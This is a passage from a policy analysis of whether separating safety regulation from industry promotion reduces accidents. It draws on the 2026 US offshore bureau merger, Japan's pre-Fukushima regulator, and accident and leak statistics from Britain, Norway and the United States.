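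The critics' more immediate worry is staffing. The two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time employees under President Biden and about 1,000 by April 2026, and the administration has proposed 874. Its 2027 budget would cut their funding by 42 per cent and their staff by 20 per cent, apparently measured from an earlier headcount. BSEE's top official in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels", and the administration put him on leave after the press reported the comment. According to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026), Burgum told a hearing in May that he wants "more inspectors" and that the savings will come from centralising support staff. Both could happen, but the smaller bureau also has more to do, because the 2025 budget law requires many more lease sales and the MMA will license and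 police a new seabed mining industry.

These cuts could weaken safety whether or not the bureaus merged, and they began while BSEE was still separate. That will make it hard to tell from later accidents how the merger itself affected safety.

On 8 July, two days before Burgum signed the order, Huffman and three other Democrats asked GAO to examine the reorganisation. GAO confirmed it had received the request and said it was deciding whether and when to take it up.

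The merger is legally complete but unfinished in practice. BOEM and BSEE managers may keep their old authority until the MMA's director replaces it. The new bureau has published notices on BSEE's old website, including *MMA Monitors Gulf of America Oil and Gas Activities*. The director has until April 2027 to settle the new structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement, and until July 2027 to report on improvements to inspections.

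The promotional work has moved faster. Within a week of the order, the MMA published a proposed notice for the country's first offshore sale of critical mineral leases (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*). On 3 August it proposed changes to the safety rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, which the Department of the Interior presented as part of "American Energy Dominance" (Oil & Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*). The department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* had promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" from the merger. But the Trump administration had already tried to ease the Arctic rules once before (Anchondo 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*), when BSEE was still a separate bureau.

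## What happened in Japan, where the nuclear regulator sat inside the industry ministry?

Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it stayed there until after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. A parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator had let the plant's owner put off work that might have prevented the accident. The ministry was partly responsible, but official bodies outside it made some of the same mistakes.

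### A regulator inside METI

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) opened in 2001 as a special agency attached to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Both the ministry and its energy agency promoted nuclear power. NISA had its own head and staff, so the arrangement was a little like the American one after 2010, with separate agencies under one minister. METI's minister signed reactor licences and was required by law to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion.

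Japan had a second safety body outside METI. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), in the Cabinet Office, wrote safety guides and repeated NISA's licensing reviews. The minister had to consider its opinion but did not have to follow it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes two kinds of staff at NISA, the nuclear regulator. "Policy makers" had joined METI, the industry ministry, from university and expected to work in several of its departments. Government officials normally changed jobs every two or three years, but NISA hoped to keep its policy makers for at least three. "Experts" joined in mid-career, mostly from private companies, including reactor manufacturers and operators, and changed jobs only within NISA.

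A policy maker might therefore spend three years regulating reactors and then move to an office that promoted building more of them, which gave him or her a reason not to annoy future colleagues. The experts did not face that problem, but many had come from the industry they now regulated.

### The treaty and the 2007 review

Article 8(2) of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), to which Japan is a party, requires "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy". It does not require the two to be in different ministries. Article 8(1) requires the regulator to have enough authority, competence, money and staff, so a country could meet one requirement but not the other.

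In June 2007 an IAEA team that included ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing NISA. It concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, as IAEA standards required, and suggested only that Japanese law might make this clearer. This finding concerned only the energy agency. METI itself also promoted nuclear power, and its minister was responsible for both agencies.

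The team did notice several weaknesses. It said that the responsibilities of Japan's safety bodies seemed "intertwined", and recommended clarifying the roles of NISA and the NSC. It suggested changing the schedule for rotating staff, especially senior managers, because it was concerned that NISA was losing knowledge. It did not raise the conflict of interest. The team also recorded that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those its plants were designed to survive, because officials considered the plants safe enough. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily.

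The IAEA team had the impression that NISA tended to "direct and overrule" operators instead of listening to them. Five years later, the parliamentary inquiry found almost the opposite. Both could be right, because a regulator can be bossy about small technical decisions and still give way on anything that would close a reactor.

The review team relied heavily on NISA's own documents and self-assessment, and the review was not meant to be an audit. A paper published by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ) notes that the review's scope was limited and that Japan had not asked for the follow-up review. Eco-Business' *Japan's nuclear regulatory reform may be easier said than done* reports that Japan also did little about the advice it received.

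### What the regulators left undone

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling. The reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. A tsunami then flooded the site to about 14 metres and destroyed most of the emergency power supply. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

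Parliament set up its own commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and described several precautions NISA could have demanded.

The Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its earthquake guidelines in 2006, and NISA, the regulator inside the industry ministry, told operators to check their plants against them. The deadline was June 2009, but TEPCO decided on its own to postpone it to January 2016. NISA knew that the Fukushima Daiichi plant needed strengthening and allowed the delay. When the earthquake came in March 2011, TEPCO had not reinforced any of the three reactors that later melted down. The commission that investigated the accident suspected that the shaking damaged one of them before the tsunami arrived, but nobody could get inside to check.

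NISA and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all its power. NISA made no rule about this, gave TEPCO no specific instructions, and kept no records of its evaluations. It accepted a method for estimating tsunami heights from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers without checking whether the method was sound, although power companies had improperly influenced its development.

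Regulators also told operators that they did not need to consider a total power failure, because it was unlikely and other safeguards existed. They then asked the operators to write the report justifying this. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the evidence from NISA.

Finally, NISA did not pass on to TEPCO one part of an American security order issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That part, known as B.5.b, required plants to prepare to keep their reactors cool after a large fire or explosion. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed these measures on and TEPCO had adopted them.

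The commission described the regulators' independence from operators, politicians and the promoting ministries as "a mockery". But it first discussed the operators' lobbying and the regulators' own reluctance to admit that plants might be unsafe, and then said that NISA's place in METI had made matters worse. Its summary gives no example of METI's minister or energy agency overruling NISA on a safety rule.

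### The ministry or the utility's expertise?

NISA may have deferred to TEPCO mainly because TEPCO knew more about its reactors than NISA did. NAIIC said that the regulators' lack of expertise had resulted in "regulatory capture". If so, NISA would probably have deferred to TEPCO whichever ministry it belonged to.

The NSC's behaviour supports this objection. In 1991 one of its panels left the details of preparing for severe accidents to the operators, citing their "technical competency" and "expertise". The NSC could also act like a promoter, even though it was not part of METI. During a review of its nuclear emergency guidelines that began in 2006, it worried that better preparations would alarm people who had been told that the plants were safe, and might strengthen opposition to a project to use plutonium fuel.

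Experts also disagreed about the tsunami risk. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the final report of a separate cabinet-appointed inquiry, describes a warning in a 2002 government earthquake study that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Some seismologists agreed, while others expected such earthquakes only in particular places. Hardly anyone expected one as large as the 2011 earthquake. NISA's position in METI cannot explain why the Central Disaster Management Council, which planned for natural disasters generally, left the Fukushima scenario out of its discussion of countermeasures in 2006.

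TEPCO estimated a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a tsunami larger than the plant was designed to withstand, and decided that the risk was not high. That is about 0.4 per cent over 40 years, which seems high for an event that might melt several reactors. Even a cautious regulator, though, would have had trouble justifying an expensive sea wall while seismologists disagreed.

A lack of expertise explains the other omissions less well. NISA did not need to understand earthquakes better than TEPCO to see that TEPCO had missed a deadline, or to relay an American security measure. Protecting backup power from flooding would have made sense even while the dispute about the trench continued.

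NISA's position inside METI and its shortage of expertise partly overlap as explanations, because METI moved policy makers to new posts just as they were learning the job. However, frequent rotation was a rule across the Japanese government, so transferring NISA to another ministry would not have ended it, though it would have made officials less likely to return to promoting nuclear power.

I think lack of expertise best explains why NISA accepted the industry's methods, while a wish to keep reactors running better explains why it failed to act on what it knew. METI encouraged that wish, but so did years of telling the public that nuclear power was safe. A new safety rule could look like an admission that the old ones had been inadequate, and operators feared that opponents would use it in court. An independent regulator could become just as reluctant to act if it had spent years giving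 similar assurances.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

Within three months of the accident, the government planned to take NISA out of METI, partly because another IAEA team had called for a more independent regulator (The Japan Times, 2011). The opposition parties wanted to go further than the government's bill. Sawada (2012), in *Easy Establishment of Japan's Nuclear Regulatory Agency Won't Be Permitted*, describes how they turned the proposed regulator into an "Article 3 Committee". This legal form, named after an article of Japan's law on government organisation, lets a commission make decisions in its own name instead of only advising a minister.

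The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both NISA and the NSC in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry, but as an external body with its own powers, so it resembles the American commission created in 1974 more than an ordinary ministry department. The merger addressed the IAEA's complaint about intertwined roles. It also ended the second official safety review, though the NSC's record suggests that Japan lost little as a result.

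The reform also limited staff rotation through a no-return rule, which bars officials who join the regulator from going back to jobs promoting nuclear power. Science 2.0 reports new limits on NRA members taking jobs in METI or the nuclear industry. NAIIC wanted Japan to apply the no-return rule "without exception".

A strict rule may discourage ambitious civil servants from joining an agency they cannot easily leave. The regulator then has to find its experts elsewhere, often in the industry it regulates. CNIC, an anti-nuclear group, reported in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that companies regulated by the NRA had lent it staff, some of whom worked in its licensing departments. These staff are not allowed to handle matters involving their own employer. CNIC concedes that they are not a particularly large share of the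 NRA's 1,064 employees, but says their number has grown significantly since 2012.

An IAEA team examined the new regulator, the NRA, in January 2016 and found that it had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed more technical competence as Japan prepared to restart reactors (IAEA (2016)). The team also wanted stronger inspections. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said that the 2007 mission had raised the same problem and Japan had never acted on it, according to *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). Leaving METI had evidently improved the regulator's independence faster than its inspections.

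### Restarts and pressure

Operators needed the NRA's approval under new safety standards before they could restart their reactors, and the process has been slow. Nuclear plants produced 101 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the consultancy GlobalData expects only about 123 by 2035, partly because of licensing difficulties (Power Technology, *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData*, 2026). Another plant restarted in January 2026, almost 15 years after the accident (PINA, *Japan restarts nuclear power plant almost 15 years since Fukushima disaster*, 2026).

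In November 2024 the NRA rejected the application to restart the second reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. This was its first formal refusal under the new standards. The refusal is better evidence of independence than slow reviews, which might only mean that the NRA has too few experts.

Although the NRA is separate from the industry ministry, it still depends on companies for much of its evidence. In September 2026 Chubu Electric said it would withdraw its applications for two reactors at Hamaoka after an independent committee examined the earthquake data the company had given the regulator. *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that workers had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data. The manipulation had gone on for years, and the company's president and chairperson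 resigned (*Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*, Japan Today). Boeing had similarly kept important information from the FAA.

METI can still promote nuclear power, and its plans have become more ambitious. In July 2026 the government adopted revised guidelines, which METI had drafted, with targets for replacing up to five reactors by the 2040s and up to 14 by the 2050s. Parliament allowed public financing for these projects that month. The government again promised to make "maximum use" of nuclear power, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

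These targets make each refusal by the NRA more awkward for the government, though they do not oblige the NRA to approve anything. It can be hard to tell whether a regulator has given in, as a recent decision on anti-terrorism facilities shows. In 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down both reactors at its Sendai plant for several months because it had not finished the required facilities by the deadline. In August 2026 the NRA extended the deadlines for such facilities, which spared at least one reactor a shutdown (Ziegler (2026), in *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*). The old deadlines may have been unrealistic, and the NRA changed them openly, whereas NISA had quietly let TEPCO miss its earthquake deadline. But the extension also suited the government, which wants the country's reactors running.

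## Did accidents become rarer after the splits?

Accidents became rarer after several of the splits, but none of the figures can show that separation caused the decline. Governments usually changed other things at the same time, and disasters are so rare that it would take centuries to confirm even a halving of the risk. Trends in smaller events, such as gas leaks, become clear sooner, but Britain began its official count of leaks only after the split.

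### British deaths before and after 1991

British offshore accidents killed 96 people from 1979 to 1990, or eight a year, excluding the 167 who died on Piper Alpha (Hansard, 1991). The HSE took over offshore safety regulation in April 1991, and Hansard (2002) records 39 deaths between then and March 2002, or about three and a half a year. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) lists four in the ten years to 2021.

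Much of the early fall came before the HSE took over. Deaths averaged about nine a year up to 1985 and between four and five a year from 1986 to 1989, again excluding Piper Alpha. The oil price crashed in early 1986, which probably reduced drilling and construction. Deaths rose to 13 in 1990, but six of them occurred in one helicopter accident.

The HSE's recent count also looks better than it should because it excludes deaths in helicopter flights to and from platforms, since another regulator handles aviation. In 2009/10 the HSE announced a third year running without a death in the areas it regulated, according to BBC News' *Oil and gas industry offshore safety warning issued*. Mondaq's *HSE warns oil and gas industry to improve offshore safety* notes that 17 offshore workers had died while travelling.

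Serious injuries fell later than deaths. Hansard (1999) reports the number of major injuries in British oil and gas extraction, including a few onshore sites. There were between 64 and 95 a year from 1986–87 to 1992–93, a period that includes the HSE's first two years in charge. The number then dropped to 58 in 1993–94 and 42 the year after. The safety case regulations took effect in May 1993, so the timing fits the new rules better than the change of ministry. It also fits the spending on platforms after Piper Alpha, because some of that work took years to finish.

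Ordinary deaths and injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. Judging by deaths, British platforms seemed to be becoming safer in the years before Piper Alpha exploded. The death rate was 0.6 per 1,000 workers in 1982, 0.1 in 1986 and 0.2 in 1987. The energy minister Peter Morrison gave Parliament these figures fifteen days after the explosion, and the 1986 rate was the lowest in his table (Hansard, 1988).

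### Why disasters cannot settle the question

Suppose an industry has one disaster every ten years on average, and splitting its regulator halves that rate. A researcher comparing equal periods before and after the split wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of crediting the split if it had no effect, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it did halve the rate.

If the split made no difference, each disaster is equally likely to fall before or after it. If the rate halved, only a third of the disasters should come after the split, because 0.05 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05) = ⅓. The task is therefore like telling a fair coin from one that comes up heads a third of the time. The number of disasters needed is roughly

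n = [(1.645 × √(½ × ½) + 0.842 × √(⅓ × ⅔)) ÷ (½ − ⅓)]² ≈ 54

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard statistical values for a 5 per cent error and an 80 per cent chance of detection. One year before the split and one year after it produce 0.15 disasters between them. Collecting 54 would therefore take about 360 years on each side, with some 36 disasters before the split and 18 after it.

In practice people judge a reform after a decade or two, but even twenty years without a disaster is much weaker evidence that a split worked than most people would think, though it is some evidence. The chance of twenty years passing without a disaster is 37 per cent if the rate halved and 14 per cent if it didn't change. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after twenty years without a disaster, be about 73 per cent confident that the split had worked.

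An early disaster is also weak evidence that a split has failed. Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one disaster in the first five years is 22 per cent. So the Three Mile Island accident, four years after the NRC opened, does not by itself show that the American split had failed.

Before-and-after comparisons also tend to make reforms that follow a disaster look more effective than they were. Suppose accidents happen at a constant average rate of one every ten years, and a government splits the agency straight after one. The twenty years before the split will include that accident and, on average, two others, while the twenty years after will include an average of two. Accidents will seem to have fallen by a third even though the risk hasn't changed. Most of the six changes compared here followed a disaster closely enough for this to matter.

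### What gas leaks can add

A precursor indicator, such as the number of serious leaks, gives researchers many more events to work with. By the same formula, if an industry has 15 serious leaks a year and a reform halves them, researchers could detect the change with two and a half years of data from each side of the reform. With 200 leaks a year, they could detect a fall of only a tenth with about six years on each side.

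These sums assume that leaks happen independently and at a steady rate. Real leaks are more uneven, because some platforms leak far more than others and a bad year for maintenance can affect many platforms at once. The researcher therefore needs more data than these sums suggest, though still far less than 360 years' worth.

Britain has no comparable count of leaks from before the split. When a member of Parliament asked in July 1988 how many gas leaks companies had reported each year since 1979, Morrison replied that officials could find out only at "disproportionate cost". Wired-Gov's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2* (2003) gives 1 October 1992 as the start of the HSE's published series. The inspectors had changed ministries 18 months earlier, so the series can show how leaks changed under the HSE, but not whether the HSE did better than the Department of Energy.

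*What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, is the most careful study of the British leaks. Companies reported 4,294 leaks between 1992 and 2012, about 215 a year. After allowing for the number of installations and their type, age, location and water depth, the economists found that leaks fell by 3.2 per cent a year between 1995 and 2011. They credit the decline to both the companies and the regulator, working under the safety case system.

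The economists' own results leave room for doubt. In a version of the model that estimates each year separately, leaks stayed within about 8 per cent of their 1995 level until 2004. They were 42 per cent below it by 2008, when safety cases had been compulsory for well over a decade. The same version puts 2011 at almost five times the 1995 level, which is hard to reconcile with falling raw counts, so its yearly estimates need some caution. When the economists added the oil price to the model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant.

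The oil price could affect leaks in several ways. Offshore Technology quotes an admission that operators "cut back too far on maintenance" when prices were low in the 1990s, and reports heavy spending on repairs after an HSE inspection programme. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* adds that high prices encouraged more drilling around marginal fields while platforms were ageing. HSE had also set targets for reducing the more serious leaks. Low prices may have hidden an early benefit from safety cases, or the later repairs and targets may account for most of the reduction in leaks.

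Leaks and deaths do not always rise and fall together, either. In 2009/10, the third year in which the HSE recorded no deaths, serious leaks rose from 61 to 85. According to SHP's *First fatalities for five years dampen offshore safety improvements*, leaks fell to 52 two years later, the lowest in a decade, but workers died for the first time in five years. Falls and dropped loads can kill workers and have little to do with gas, so a regulator could be improving on one measure and getting worse on the other.

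A simple count also doesn't reflect how bad each leak was. The Elgin platform in the North Sea leaked gas for about seven weeks in 2012, and this counts as one event in a yearly total. When leaks are sorted by severity, the HSE's count of major and significant ones fell from 47 in 2012 to 16 in 2021, while minor ones fell only from 58 to 53. The *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) from OEUK, the industry's trade association, shows no major leaks in 2024 or 2025, though its figures are provisional and unvalidated.

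### How reporting changes the numbers

Changes in how injuries are reported can make safety appear to improve or hide a real improvement. Britain introduced new injury reporting rules in 1996, and initial figures for major injuries in oil and gas extraction fell from 45 in 1995–96 to 29 the next year. Ministers warned Parliament that the two years were not comparable and that later information put the second figure at perhaps 49, so injuries may have risen slightly.

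The leak figures have a similar problem. The HSE's count for 2021 includes 22 spills of diesel, helicopter fuel and other liquids that did not come from oil production, while its count for 2012 includes none because it did not then classify such spills. The HSE calculates a rate of 67 leaks for every million barrels of oil equivalent produced per day in both years. Without those spills, the 2021 rate would be about 51, a fall of roughly a quarter.

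Accident counts can be incomplete even under a fixed rule. In 2000, consultants searched four databases of accidents on floating installations in British waters. None was complete, and the accident rates they calculated depended on which sources they used, according to HSE's *Accident statistics for fixed offshore units on the UK Continental Shelf 1980-2005*.

A split could itself change how many leaks companies report. A stricter regulator may persuade companies to report leaks they used to ignore, so the count could rise even as platforms became safer. Companies that fear punishment may instead report fewer. British operators set themselves a target of halving leaks by April 2013, which gave managers a reason to fix pipes but also to leave doubtful cases out of the count. The main advantage of counting deaths is that they are much harder to hide.

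### The HSE's evaluation of safety cases

The HSE tried to measure the effect of the new British rules directly in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), which used risk estimates from the safety cases of 13 installations. The estimates implied four deaths a year across the 13 before the operators' planned improvements and 1.19 after them, a fall of about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall.

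These were predictions by the operators and their contractors, and some of the work was still unfinished. The starting figure also looks too high. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so if they were typical, about 50 people a year would have died across the industry. The actual average from 1979 to 1990 was about 22, even including Piper Alpha. The HSE thought the 13 were reasonably representative in age and type, though it had not formally tested this. It also argued that many of the errors would cancel out when comparing before and after. That is reasonable for a single platform, but less so for a total that depends on three of them.

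The HSE said the reduction was very probably due to a combination of factors, including other laws, commercial redesign of old platforms and the industry's own response to Piper Alpha. Researchers from Aberdeen University asked 21 companies what had shaped their systems for managing safety. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced them, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Since the regulations came from that report, the companies may not have been able to separate the effects of the two.

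According to the evaluation, by March 1995 the HSE had sent operators 588 written queries serious enough to prevent it from accepting a safety case. In a small sample of its queries, about 10 per cent led to a tangible safety improvement, such as new equipment. The rest led to clearer explanations or additional information. The HSE replied to sceptics that companies prepared more thoroughly because they knew inspectors would examine their work. This is plausible, but nobody can measure that benefit.

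Among 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 per cent felt more confident that someone was managing the risks. This evidence concerns safety cases, which the Department of Energy could in principle have introduced itself. The evaluation did not examine whether having the HSE run them made a difference.

### Norway's risk indicators

Norway has the best data for judging a split, because it began an annual survey of offshore risk a few years before its 2004 split. The survey, known by its Norwegian initials RNNP, estimates the risk that workers will die in a major accident from counts of dangerous events such as leaks, well incidents and ships on a collision course with a platform. The result is averaged over three years so that one bad event does not dominate.

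Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Annual Report 2011* describes disaster risk as fairly stable over the previous five or six years, at a lower level than in the five years before. The risk therefore fell around 2005 or 2006, soon after the split. In no other case did a measure of disaster risk fall so close to the time of the split.

There are other good explanations, though. The PSA said that leaks had fallen substantially by 2007 through "a purposeful multi-year commitment by the industry". It attributed the lower risk from passing ships mainly to traffic centres that monitored the sea around platforms. The new safety regulations of 2001 may have helped too. The three-year average also makes any change hard to date, so it is difficult to tell an effect of the split from the effect of something that began in 2002.

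The indicators also varied widely in later years, while the regulator's structure stayed the same. Well incidents rose from 11 in 2008 to 28 in 2010, then fell to 13 in 2011. Leaks above 0.1 kilograms a second stayed at about 15 a year for three years, then fell to 11. If Norway had split its agency in 2010, the next year's figures would have made the split look very effective.

The PSA wrote that "no known quantitative methods are available" for measuring the impact of its regulatory work as a whole. It still thought that its supervision helped, and pointed out that foreign investigators had praised the Norwegian model after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. That praise is evidence about Norway's reputation and the design of its rules, but it does not measure what inspectors achieved. Norway's Auditor General later found little effect in the four cases it examined closely.

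### The American figures

American nuclear power has had too few severe accidents to show whether they became rarer after the split. Under the AEC, fuel partly melted in 1966 at the breeder reactor on Lake Erie whose safety the agency's expert panel had doubted. Half a core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, under the NRC. The NRC has overseen far more years of reactor operation, so one accident under each agency suggests a lower rate since the split, but one more under either would change the comparison greatly.

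It is also unclear which agency deserves the credit or the blame. In March 1975, two months after the NRC opened, a fire damaged hundreds of safety-related cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which the AEC had licensed. Some of the later improvements also began under the AEC. The NRC's *No Undue Risk* records that by 1976 regulators had ordered 64 safety upgrades at Humboldt Bay, a small Californian reactor that opened in 1962.

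The clearest improvement came in the 1980s, when unplanned automatic shutdowns, which are commonly tracked as possible precursors to reactor accidents, fell from several a year at a typical plant to one or two. This was at least five years after the split but soon after the Three Mile Island accident, which led the NRC to tighten its rules and the industry to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and shows their owners' chief executives how their plants compare with others. Owners also earn more when a reactor runs without interruption. Any of these factors could have reduced shutdowns even without a separate regulator.

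The airline record is more impressive. In 1996, crashes of ValuJet and TWA planes killed 340 people. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. But airlines were also installing better systems to warn pilots that they were about to hit the ground, and sharing safety data they had previously kept to themselves. Congress had encouraged this sharing in the same 1996 act that changed the FAA's mandate. A team of officials and companies then worked on the most common causes of fatal crashes. European airlines also became much safer over the same period, although the change in mandate applied only to the US regulator.

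The official American series also has a break five months after Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce, which complicates comparisons of accidents before and after the change. In March 1997 the FAA moved scheduled planes with ten or more seats from its commuter rules to its airline rules, so their accidents began to count as airline accidents.

Offshore drilling offers little evidence in either direction. BSEE regulated safety separately for nearly 15 years without another spill like Deepwater Horizon. If such spills happen once in 40 years on average, there was a 69 per cent chance of going that long without one even if safety hadn't improved. Smaller accidents continued, including a platform explosion in 2012 that killed three workers. Losses of well control are a better measure, but there are usually fewer than ten a year. If there were seven a year before the split, a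 researcher would need about five years of data on each side of it to detect a halving. Companies also had fewer chances to lose control of a well, because the government stopped deep-water drilling for several months in 2010 and companies drilled less after oil prices collapsed in 2014.

### Which cases isolate separation best?

The evidence from each case is stronger if little else changed around the time of the split and if someone was already counting accidents before it. By these criteria, Norway offers the strongest evidence and Japan the weakest.

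| Rank | Case | What helps the comparison | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norway, 2004 | No disaster; same ministry and inspectors; risk indicators from before and after | New rules in 2001; the industry's campaign against leaks; ship traffic centres |
| 2 | US nuclear, 1975 | No recent disaster; mostly the same staff; four years before Three Mile Island | Few severe accidents; more reactors; more safety research |
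| 3 | US aviation, 1996 | Only the wording changed inside the agency | No real separation; new technology; shared data; a break in the series in 1997 |
| 4 | US offshore, 2011 | Major new rules came a year before the split of leasing from safety | Deepwater Horizon; the drilling halt; oil prices; few events |
| 5 | British offshore, 1991 | Long records of deaths | New ministry, staff, money and rules together; no earlier count of leaks |
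| 6 | Japan, 2012 | Very little | Fukushima; new standards; nearly all reactors shut for years |

Ranking American nuclear power second is debatable. Of all the deep splits, it best isolates the effect of the change, because the same people kept doing the same work under new commissioners. But there were so few accidents to count before 1979 that researchers can learn more from the NRC's decisions in its first four years than from its accident record.

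The evidence at the top of the table is also limited because the changes in Norway and at the FAA were slight. A small effect there would not rule out a large one from a more thorough split.

A government planning a split could make its effect on safety much easier to judge by counting accident precursors for several years beforehand and keeping the reporting rules unchanged afterwards. Safety after the American merger of 2026 can at least be compared with BSEE's figures from earlier years, though the staff cuts will make it harder to isolate the merger's effect.

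## What do studies across many agencies find?

Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a split from everything else that changed at the time. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing many agencies. In the largest such comparison, US agencies that combine regulation with other work scored about a sixth lower than the rest on official ratings, but this doesn't show that splitting them would raise their scores. Studies of ocean shipping and competition policy add some evidence, though none of the studies here measure accidents.

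### Agencies with more than one job

Carrigan made the comparison in *Structured to Fail?*, a 2012 dissertation that became a book in 2017. The figures here come from the dissertation, which uses ratings from the Program Assessment Rating Tool. President George W. Bush's budget office used this tool to grade nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Half of each grade depended on whether the programme had achieved its goals, and Carrigan used only that half. He combined the results for 1,062 programmes into one score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with more funding. He counted an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and one non-regulatory programme.

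| | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies that only regulate | 11 | 63.3 |
| Agencies that do not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Mixed agencies | 38 | 47.9 |
| Regulatory programmes of mixed agencies | 38 | 49.0 |
| Other programmes of mixed agencies | 38 | 48.2 |

The mixed agencies scored 9 points below all the others taken together. If they were really no different, a gap this large would turn up by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. After Carrigan allowed for funding and political leaning, the gap was 9.5 points, or about 20 per cent of the average mixed agency's score. It was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department instead.

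Mixed agencies did about equally badly at regulation and at their other work. If officials were neglecting regulation in favour of tasks that are easier to measure, they should have done well at those tasks. The result fits better with the idea that conflicting goals confuse staff. In government surveys, 29 per cent of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 per cent elsewhere. But controlling for these answers shrank the performance gap between mixed and other agencies by only about 14 per cent, and by almost nothing when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department.

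The measurement theory may still be right, because the ratings could reflect only what someone had managed to measure. Biber's "secondary goals" are hard to measure, so they are the most likely to be missing from the scores.

Some agencies with several jobs, such as those that combined research or grant-making with other work, did not score significantly lower than the rest. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that agencies with more programmes did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Having to do both is very close to a dual mandate, and this finding is the best statistical support for separating promotion from regulation.

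The earlier comparison defined mixed agencies much more loosely. In their 2015 review, Carrigan and Poole give the Internal Revenue Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service as examples, though neither has a hazardous industry to promote. Another of their examples, the Bureau of Land Management, resembles the old offshore regulator because it leases public land to oil companies and regulates their drilling. An average across all 38 is weak evidence about agencies of that kind.

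The ratings also depended partly on who gave them. Agencies with a conservative leaning scored higher under Bush. Being about as conservative as Interior, rather than about as liberal as Labor, was associated with a score about 11 points higher, a larger difference than the gap between mixed agencies and the others. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* also cites earlier studies in which liberal agencies fared worse. Carrigan controlled for political leaning, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. But his comparisons did not control for whether political appointees or career officials ran each agency, and Carrigan and Poole report that agencies under appointees scored lower.

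### Would a split close the gap?

Carrigan writes that the results suggest separating the two kinds of work would raise an average mixed agency's score by 20 per cent. This forecast of how an agency would change is based on differences between agencies. He had only one score for each agency, covering the whole period, so he could not measure how any agency's score changed after a split. The budget office re-rated only some programmes each year, which ruled out a comparison over time.

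The agencies in his data most like a newly separated safety agency are those that only regulate. They scored about 14 points higher than the regulatory programmes of mixed agencies. But there were only 11 of them, and a standard 95 per cent range for the difference runs from roughly −1 to 29 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to a very large one.

Carrigan and Poole report that researchers and officials generally recommend splitting an agency with competing missions. The work they cite in support is mostly theoretical and includes no study that measured a large group of agencies before and after a split. Carrigan's argument for sometimes keeping such an agency whole also draws on theory, using a mathematical model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017).

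Agencies with the same combination of jobs can also behave differently. Carrigan and Poole describe Sharon Gilad's comparison of Britain's Financial Services Authority with the banking supervisors at the Bank of Israel. Both had to keep banks from taking dangerous risks and protect banks' customers from bad products. When the press and politicians demanded more for customers, the British regulator responded enthusiastically and neglected the banks' risks, while the Israeli supervisors resisted the pressure. Britain was more exposed when the financial crisis came. The two agencies responded differently because they saw their purposes differently.

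### What investors thought of a split

In *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*, Marín Uribe and Sicotte studied how investors reacted when the US government divided one maritime agency's duties between two agencies.

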